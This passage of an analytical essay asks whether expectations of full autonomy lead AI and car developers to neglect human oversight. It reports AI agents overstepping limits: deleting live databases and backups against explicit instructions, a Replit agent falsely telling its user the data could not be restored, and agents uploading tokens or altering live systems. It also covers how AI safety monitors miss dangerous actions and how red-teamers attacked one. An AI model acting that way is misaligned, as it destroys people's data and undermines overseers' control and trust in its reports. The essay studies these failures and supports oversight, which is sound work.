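| Approval prompt | Refuse a command that would delete records | The worker may click yes without reading |
| Log | Notice that the agent has merged 4,000 records instead of the expected 400, and stop it | Nobody may be watching |
| Review of the result | Check a sample of merged records before they go live | The sample may contain no errors |
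| Undo | Restore the database from a backup | The backup may be old or missing |

Reviewing the result is harder than it looks because a sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of the merges are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time. The plan is easier to check because it comes early, is written in ordinary language, and requires only one decision instead of dozens.

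Restricted permissions and undo would still be useful after full autonomy, since even an agent that needs no supervisor will sometimes make mistakes. A developer that expects full autonomy soon therefore has little reason to leave these tools out. That expectation would better explain neglect of approval prompts and of readable plans and logs, which are mainly useful to a supervisor.

### How people use approval prompts

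The best usage data come from Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask for approval by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could also let it run without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

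Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many serious errors people missed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

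Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a person in the loop in some way. These estimates are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000.

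People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are probably harder to spot. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, which would be true whatever the developer expected about autonomy.

By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. Careful users could also approve that many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted rather than found errors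 in the plan.

### Automated checks and tired approvers

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which hands most approvals to a second AI model. This classifier examines actions that could do damage and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorized. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans on August 14, 2026.

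To compare the classifier with human approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The software never ran the dangerous command, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The table shows the results, calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

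| | Person blocked the command | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on complacency would predict this decline, since almost every earlier prompt had been harmless.

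Keeping the human approver as a backup would have added little. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the owner of a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because people get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. The study compared auto mode with ordinary prompts, not with the best prompts a designer could produce. A person who saw only a few prompts a day, each for an action a classifier had already flagged, might read them properly.

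Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Even after making auto mode the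 default, the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode is good evidence against a strong version of the claim that expecting full autonomy soon leads developers to neglect oversight. Anthropic builds the models and expects them to improve quickly, yet it spent months developing and testing a safeguard for the agents it sells now. But that safeguard replaces the human approver, which a developer might also choose to do if it expected human approvers to become unnecessary. The decision seems reasonable whatever the motive, because the replacement caught far more in testing.

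### Two deletions of live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to make no changes without his approval, but it deleted his live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

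SaaStr, the software community that Lemkin founded, says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. But nothing in the software enforced those warnings. The agent was also working on live data, because Replit used one database for both development and the finished app. Lemkin had not realized this.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that new apps would use a separate development database by default. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now edits the development database, and changes to its structure reach the live one when the user publishes the app. If the agent deletes a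 column by mistake, the user has a chance to notice before publishing.

The deletion shows that Replit lacked a basic safeguard, the separation of test data from live data. Programmers used this safeguard long before AI agents existed, and it would still be useful if Replit's agent needed no supervisor, so expecting full autonomy soon is a poor explanation for its absence. The deletion doesn't show why it was missing. Replit may have wanted to keep the product simple for people who don't program, or it may not have foreseen the problem.

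A similar accident happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes it in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not work. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.

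The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories and emails, and restored a three-month-old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

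Railway, the company that hosted the data, later recovered all of it. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that people who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. But when a program, such as the agent, sent the same instruction directly to Railway's servers, the deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

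Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens existed but Railway's design made it easiest to create one with more access than the job required. In either case, better restrictions on the token would probably have prevented the deletion.

Abdelwahab attributes the lack of an undo to the interface's history. Railway built the interface for engineers' own scripts, and an engineer who writes a script to delete a volume usually intends to delete it. Agents later began using the same interface, but their actions matched their instructions less reliably. Railway therefore seems to have relied on an old assumption about its users rather than on a forecast of full autonomy.

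The idea that developers neglect oversight because they expect full autonomy soon might apply better to Cursor, which sold the agent. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy live systems. The guardrails did not stop this command, but that doesn't show that Cursor invested too little in them, let alone that it did so because it expected better models. Crane's account is also one side of a dispute, from a customer who had been harmed and had already contacted lawyers.

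In both accidents, nobody had a chance to refuse the deletion. A confirmation prompt might have helped, but delaying the deletion protects the data even if the supervisor is asleep.

Similar accidents are still happening. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported in October that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year's lecture notes along with the syllabus. These cases show that agents can still do serious damage during simple tasks, but not how often.

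### What developers disclose

A survey of many products is better evidence of general neglect than a few accidents are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. The table shows some of its findings on oversight and safety.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
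| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. Two of the five agents that work in a web browser gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Business platforms often leave customers to set up guardrails.

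Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so the index may miss safeguards that developers built but did not describe in public. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The index is strong evidence that buyers often can't tell how well they will be able to supervise an agent, but weaker evidence that the tools are missing. Casper, Bailey and colleagues' first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), also found plenty of information on what agents could do but little on safety.

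The differences between developers do not fit well with the idea that expecting full autonomy soon leads them to neglect oversight. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, and large AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally disclosed the most. These companies build the most capable models and probably expect full autonomy sooner than most firms that sell business software. If that expectation were the main cause of neglect, they should have disclosed less than the others. However, they are also richer and under more scrutiny, and a company can publish a lot about safety without giving users good tools for checking its agents.

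### Building for the next model

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a way of developing products that closely resembles premise 2. "We build for the model six months from now," he said in a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, and he advised founders of other companies to do the same. Engineers at Ramp, a financial software company that is an Anthropic customer, refuse to build for the model that exists today, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with them.

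Cherny was talking mainly about scaffolding, the software that developers put around a model to improve its performance. He said it might improve results by 10% to 20% in some areas, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. A developer can often get the same improvement by waiting. Rosenberg made the same point about buyers who delay because they expect something better, and delaying makes sense for scaffolding. If an agent only writes slightly worse code for a few months, the delay does little harm.

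But Cherny also applied the idea to what users see. Claude Code stayed in a plain text window partly because the team could not think of an interface that would still be relevant in six months. A host asked whether users might soon be able to give the model less explicit instructions. Cherny said this might take only a month, and the host took that to include the end of plan mode, which lets users review the agent's plan before it acts. In August 2026, users rejected 39% of plans, so reviewing them was evidently still useful.

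Anthropic also removed some information that helped people supervise the agent. Claude Code used to name each file it read, and the team replaced these names with a short summary. Cherny said they could not have done this six months earlier, because the model still often read the wrong file and the user had to catch the mistake. The team therefore based the decision on the current model's performance rather than on a forecast. That is a much better reason to reduce a safeguard, although Cherny gave only his impression of the performance, not measurements.

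Users complained about the change, and Anthropic added a setting that restores the details. Cherny had also tried hiding the output of commands, but Anthropic's own staff objected after a day. In both cases, the people supervising the agent wanted more information than Cherny thought they needed, and he found out quickly because he asked them.

A company that always builds for the model it expects in six months resembles the hypothetical firm that keeps renewing its six-month forecast and never builds its safeguard. However, Anthropic's forecasts have been more accurate than that firm's. New models have kept arriving, and Cherny says they have made earlier scaffolding unnecessary.

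Software for agents can also be cheap to build. Cherny said that no part of Claude Code was more than six months old, because the team kept rewriting it. If the safeguard in the earlier break-even example cost $1 million instead of $12 million, it would pay for itself in one month instead of 12, and a developer with a six-month horizon would no longer have that reason to leave it out. A short horizon is therefore a weak reason for a developer that rewrites its product twice a year not to build a better approval prompt.

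Cherny's interview is clear evidence of this reasoning, and some evidence that the reasoning influenced the interface people use to supervise the agent. It does not show that anyone rejected a needed safeguard because of that reasoning. Auto mode and the restored file details suggest that Anthropic was willing to build oversight tools when it saw that current users needed them.

### Agents inside AI laboratories

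Errors could have much worse consequences inside the companies that develop AI models. Their agents help write the code that trains and tests later models, so an unnoticed mistake could weaken the safeguards on those models too.

Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its own work with Claude Code. It also keeps a log of incidents in which agents went too far. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic says auto mode once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of its computing system and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

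Anthropic reports that its staff's average number of interventions per session with an AI agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Either better agents or more complacent supervisors could produce such a fall. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that better agents explain at least part of it. But an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, so this evidence is not independent of the technology being assessed.

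OpenAI said in October 2026 that it monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. METR had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found its coverage incomplete, and OpenAI later widened it.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the outside assessor METR ran a pilot assessment of how much risk is posed by the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies' participation is evidence against the claim of neglect, since a company that regarded oversight as a temporary nuisance would have little reason to invite outsiders to inspect it.

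In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the actions of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. They judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible." In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

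METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it.

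The August report also disclosed a lapse, which *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists among its topics as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Like METR's findings, this shows weak oversight but not its cause. Someone may have set up the agents incorrectly, managers may have decided that monitoring them was not worth the effort, or competition between laboratories may have left too little time for it.

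If the risk is low mainly because today's models are limited, as METR reasons, it may not stay low when better models arrive. A developer that expects much stronger models in six months should also expect to lose its best reason for calling the risk low. It therefore has reason to start building better monitoring now, especially if that takes months.

### Having AI oversee AI

Some AI developers hope that AI will take over much of safety research and much of the work of checking other AI systems. This hope could become an excuse for weak human oversight today. A manager who expects AI overseers next year may see little point in building better tools for human reviewers.

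The best argument for automating oversight is that people already fail at parts of it. They can't read every command from an agent that works for hours, and even the paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. If an automated check catches six times as many dangerous commands as people do, requiring a human approver could cause more harm than it prevents. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It says what matters is whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

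Testing an AI overseer requires comparing its decisions with reliable judgments about which actions were dangerous. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or a later check had flagged it. If employees stop reading what their agents do, Anthropic will find fewer such cases. The test also left out errors that neither employees nor later checks noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured 17%.

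Independent testers can fill some of this gap. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to try artificial attacks on auto mode, and used some of the results to improve the classifier. Apollo kept a second set of attacks for a later test and never showed it to Anthropic, which made it harder for Anthropic to tune the classifier to the test. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than what an agent would normally do, so the figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

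An AI overseer may also share the weaknesses of the system it checks. The early version of auto mode used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge the actions of another. The company hid the agent's explanations from the judging model so that they could not lead it to approve a dangerous action. This removes one source of shared error, but two models with similar training may still misunderstand an instruction in the same way. A human reviewer who works from different information and examines the agent's actions can help reveal such errors.

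Automating oversight depends on good human oversight, at least until people have tested the replacement. Anthropic followed roughly this order with auto mode. It released a preview in March 2026 and made auto mode the default only in August, after comparing it with human approvers. A laboratory that let human review decline before testing the replacement would lack both a working safeguard and the evidence it needed to trust a new one. Better tools for reviewers would therefore be worth building even if the laboratory expected to replace the reviewers within a year, because it would need their judgments to decide whether the AI overseer was ready.

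## Incentives that produce the same neglect

A safeguard can benefit society by more than it costs and still lose money for the company that builds it. Liability, marketing, performance targets, competition and customers' preferences can all lead a developer to neglect human supervisors, even if it knows how long it will need them. This explanation competes with the one based on expecting full autonomy soon, but both can apply to the same company.

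### Liability

The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road and so usually gets most of the blame for a crash. The company pays the whole cost of a safeguard, while drivers, victims and their insurers bear most of the harm it would prevent.

The earlier break-even calculation counted everyone's losses and gave a threshold of 12 months. If the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, the safeguard saves it $0.3 million a month instead of $1.2 million. After the $0.2 million monthly running cost, the firm gains $0.1 million a month, so it needs 120 months to recover the $12 million build cost.

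| Share of the harm the firm bears | Firm's net gain per month | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1 million | 12 months |
| Half | $0.4 million | 30 months |
| A third | $0.2 million | 60 months |
| A quarter | $0.1 million | 120 months |
| A sixth or less | None | Never worth building |

In a 60-month interim, the safeguard would bring society a net benefit of $48 million, but a firm that bears a quarter of the harm would lose $6 million by building it. Such a firm would leave it out whether it expected an interim of six months or 60, because it would lose money either way. A short forecast can change the decision only if the firm would build the safeguard under a realistic forecast, which in this example requires it to bear more than a third of the harm.

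If low liability causes the neglect, safeguards should improve when firms have to pay for more of the harm, even if they expect full autonomy just as soon.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A recent verdict may have raised Tesla's share. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

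The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that kind of road. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behavior but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

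One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the stricter suspensions in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day. But McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to almost 1.9 times the full compensatory damages. If every harm in the break-even example led to a verdict like this, the threshold would fall to just under six months, and even a firm with a six-month forecast would have reason to build the safeguard.

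Few harms lead to such a verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that earlier lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features had ended without a trial. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the Tesla's own driver, but the victims in this case were bystanders. In most states, a driver would collect nothing if a jury found them mostly at fault.

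The threshold depends heavily on how often harms lead to verdicts like this one. If one harm in ten cost the firm this much and the rest cost it nothing, the threshold would be about 39 years. At one in five, it would be about four years. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case and that dozens of similar cases were in progress. If plaintiffs win more of them, the company's calculation could change a lot.

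The verdict may still be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

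*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict against Tesla will discourage carmakers from offering driver assistance at all. The plaintiffs said the car should have had camera monitoring, limits on where Autopilot could run, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. They did not say every car needed these features, so Tesla might have avoided the claim by selling a car without Autopilot.

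This would be a serious harm if Autopilot prevents crashes, but IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents them. The Chamber's objection to the size of the award is stronger, because Tesla's punitive damages were almost five times its share of the compensatory damages. Under the Chamber's proposed limit, Tesla would still pay about $170 million, which is more than the total compensatory damages.

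### Marketing and share price

A company that sells the promise of autonomy has a reason to avoid equipment that reminds customers they are still in charge. Marketing pressure should therefore weaken alerts more than data recording, because drivers notice only the alerts. Tesla fits this pattern, since its early alerts were weak but its cars report crashes better than other carmakers' do. However, Tesla had another reason to collect data from its cars, because it uses the data to develop its software.

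California's case against Tesla shows how marketing can obscure the driver's role. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had said on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." According to Electrek (2026), the administrative judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers."

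The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided a suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). A week later, Konnath reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) that Tesla had asked a court to cancel the order.

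The state got Tesla to change its wording within months, though the company's forecasts did not change. But the case was about advertising, so it did not require better driver monitoring. It also doesn't show that Tesla left out camera monitoring earlier because of marketing.

Tesla's managers have more at stake in autonomy through the company's share price than through any single advertisement. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was "the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money or worth basically zero" (Electrek, 2022). His pay now depends on it too. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, says that Musk can earn up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares over ten years. The goals for the full award include a million robotaxis and 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. In an interview that Tesla filed with regulators, its board chair said that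 Musk's goals are also the company's.

The robotaxi goal rewards real autonomy, because Tesla can't run a million robotaxis unless the technology works. But Tesla can also sell subscriptions to a system that still needs human supervision, and stricter alerts might put some subscribers off. The award dates from 2025, so it can't explain why Tesla chose a steering-wheel sensor years earlier.

### Performance targets

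A team rewarded for fewer interventions can improve its system, or it can give people fewer chances to intervene. Suppose a car makes ten errors every 1,000 miles, and attentive drivers correct nine of them. If the drivers pay less attention and correct only six, the team can report a third fewer interventions, even though uncorrected errors have risen from one to four.

Uber's self-driving unit reportedly had a target of 13 miles between interventions. A second operator who spotted more problems could have made that target harder to reach. Nobody has shown that Uber's managers removed the second operator for this reason, and they gave other reasons.

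If targets for reducing human interventions are the cause, a developer would likely neglect safeguards that add to the recorded count, such as approval prompts, but keep those that don't, such as logs that a supervisor reads afterwards. A developer that expected to need no supervisor soon would have reason to neglect both. Companies can make the target harder to game by also measuring the share of errors that people catch, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among its approval prompts.

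### Competition

A developer that delays its release to build a safeguard may lose customers to a rival. If the delay loses it $30 million in sales, adding that to the $12 million build cost raises the threshold from 12 months to 42, even for a firm that bears all the harm. If regulation requires every firm to build the safeguard, none loses sales to a less careful rival, and the threshold falls back toward 12 months.

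Direct evidence that competition caused neglect is scarce. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars, but did not say it was trying to catch up with a competitor.

Competition may also affect what courts expect of a company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that camera monitoring and limits on where Autopilot could run were not industry custom in 2019. This was probably true of most carmakers, although GM already had a driver-facing camera in a Cadillac. If courts treat custom as a defense, each company can leave out a safeguard as long as most of its rivals do, and the first to install it gains little legal protection.

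### Customers who dislike interruptions

Customers may prefer a product that interrupts them less. Tesla's executives reportedly worried about too much beeping, and users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with approval prompts switched off. McGee's 23 strikeouts show how this preference can undermine a safeguard. A suspension that lasted beyond a restart would have been easy for Tesla to program, but it would have annoyed some of its most frequent users.

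If developers neglect oversight because customers dislike interruptions, we would expect them to neglect safeguards that are cheap but irritating, or to let users turn them off. Ford let drivers disable automatic emergency braking in the Mustang Mach-E, which the NTSB criticized in its findings on the two BlueCruise crashes. Expecting full autonomy soon would not explain Ford's choice, because emergency braking is also a useful backup in a car without a driver.

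Companies may overestimate how much customers mind being monitored. Most Subaru owners in the earlier survey kept their monitoring camera on. Subaru buyers may tolerate monitoring more than Tesla buyers do, but the result suggests that a well-designed alert need not drive many customers away.

### How incentives shape forecasts

A firm that profits from forecasting that full autonomy will arrive soon has an incentive to believe the forecast. Even if its managers are honest, they may listen more closely to an engineer who reports rapid progress than to one who expects delays.

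A small bias can change the decision. In the earlier example of an uncertain forecast, a 20% chance of a 60-month interim was enough to justify the safeguard. If optimism lowers the firm's estimate of that chance to 10%, the average interim falls to 11.4 months, just below the threshold, and the firm leaves out the safeguard. Its managers could sincerely give the short forecast as their reason, even though the hope of a higher share price had influenced that forecast.

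Expecting full autonomy soon can also affect how companies market their products. A manager who believes that a car will soon drive itself may approve a name like "Full Self-Driving" and see no harm in it. Customers who trust the name may then watch the road less closely, which increases the need for the missing safeguard.

Comparing a company's public forecasts with its internal ones could help show whether its managers believe what they tell the public. If the company promises investors autonomy in a year but budgets for five more years of supervision, the promise is marketing. If it budgets for only one more year, its managers probably believed the promise, though they may have believed it partly because of their incentives.

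Public optimism can also cost a company money. According to Electrek, Tesla objected to the use of Musk's claims about Autopilot in the Benavides trial, and the judge rejected the objection. If forecasts increase the damages a company has to pay, it has a reason to make them more carefully.

### Safety ratings

Ratings from IIHS and Euro NCAP let buyers compare cars, which gives carmakers a reason to improve driver monitoring. The NTSB said in March 2026 that both organizations already used stringent tests, while the United States still had no standard for driver monitoring.

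IIHS rated the safeguards on 11 of the first 14 Level 2 systems it evaluated as poor. This shows how little most carmakers had done before anyone graded their safeguards, but not whether the grades led them to improve. Finding that out would require comparing those systems with their successors, and with safeguards that nobody grades.

A buyer who dislikes alerts may ignore the ratings, and a carmaker can satisfy a test without solving the problem. Ford, for example, earned an acceptable rating for monitoring in a car that counted a 0.4-second glance as attention.

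### US regulation

US regulators have mostly left the design of Level 2 safeguards to carmakers. In a letter to the Department of Transportation, the NTSB (2021) wrote that no minimum standards existed for when or how a car should alert an inattentive driver. The NTSB had asked NHTSA for a way to verify that carmakers limited Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method."

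Five years later, the NTSB was still asking for basic requirements, including that all new Level 2 cars have monitoring that can minimize disengagement, complacency and misuse. The government has gone further on emergency braking, with a new federal standard that covers situations like the two Ford crashes, where a car approaches a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night.

Pressure from NHTSA led Tesla to strengthen its warnings in the 2023 recall, but the recall did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, NHTSA told Tesla of 20 crashes after the recall, including 14 that involved frontal collisions or drivers switching the system off by accident. The crash count alone is not enough to tell whether the recall reduced the risk, because it doesn't account for how far the cars had driven.

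### UN and European rules

The United Nations rules on driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for advanced Level 2 driving, hold every carmaker that sells under them to the same monitoring requirement, so a careful company doesn't lose sales to a less careful one.

These rules also allow a comparison between markets. If a carmaker monitors drivers more closely in Europe than in the United States, its forecast of full autonomy probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same managers make the forecast for both markets. The difference would show that regulation can overcome neglect, but not what caused the neglect.

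The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must account for people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A developer can't avoid this duty by forecasting that its system will soon need no supervisor. But the duty depends on what people use the system for, so an agent that merges duplicate customer records would normally fall outside it.

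### Which explanation fits which evidence

Incentives are the better explanation when a company neglects something it would still need after full autonomy, or when the neglect began before anyone forecast autonomy. Carmakers' slow adoption of collision avoidance systems meets both conditions, so a belief that drivers would soon be unnecessary can't explain it. The NTSB began calling for these systems in 1995, and in 2021 it said carmakers were still slow to adopt them, although they had proved effective.

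Expecting full autonomy soon explains the neglect of a safeguard better than incentives do when staff give that expectation as their reason and the safeguard is useful only to someone supervising the system. Musk's 2019 argument against driver monitoring meets both conditions, as does some of Cherny's reasoning about Claude Code's interface. But incentives may also have contributed in both cases, because both companies gain from products that interrupt people less.

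GM monitored drivers with a camera earlier than Tesla did, but its share price also depended less on autonomy. Comparing the two companies therefore doesn't show whether the difference came from their expectations about autonomy or their financial incentives.

McGee's car provides a more direct test. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, both sides agreed that the Autopilot package he bought lacked the hardware to become self-driving later. Tesla could not have expected a software update to free him from supervising the car, yet it had no camera-based driver monitoring. This counts against the idea that Tesla left out such monitoring because it expected full autonomy soon, although the company may have designed one monitoring system for all its cars, including those it expected to become autonomous.

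Low liability can also lead a company to neglect oversight, so the effect of forecasts should be easier to detect where the company bears most of the harm itself. An AI company whose agent deletes its own training jobs bears nearly all of the damage, so low liability can't explain weak monitoring of those jobs. Expecting full autonomy soon could explain it, but so could competition or a simple mistake.

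## What evidence would justify removing a human safeguard

A developer can keep a human safeguard until the system's results show that it works without one, rather than relying on a forecast of when the safeguard will become unnecessary. But while a person supervises the system, the results depend partly on that person, so they don't directly show how the system would perform alone.

### Why a supervised record can mislead

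Suppose a test car drives a million miles without a crash, and its safety driver takes over 200 times. If five of those takeovers prevented crashes, the car's crash record still looks the same as that of a car that needed no help. The developer therefore has to count the takeovers and judge what would have happened without each one.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator switched off the automated driving, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise, using the software it was running at the time. If the simulated car crossed someone else's recorded path, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted. For example, a driver behind the Waymo would probably have braked if it had slowed down.

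More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact, but the rest led to 29 contacts in simulation, compared with 18 real ones. The real count also covers 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag went off or would have, were simulated, so counting only real contacts would have missed them.

Simulation is informative but not conclusive. Waymo's model gave each road user a single reaction, but real reaction times vary enough to determine whether two cars collide. Waymo also built the model and had an interest in the result.

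California used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules says these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system malfunction or degradation. Waymo's figures partly support the change, since nearly all its takeovers turned out to be unnecessary. However, a few precautionary takeovers prevent crashes, and the new reports may omit them if nothing malfunctioned.

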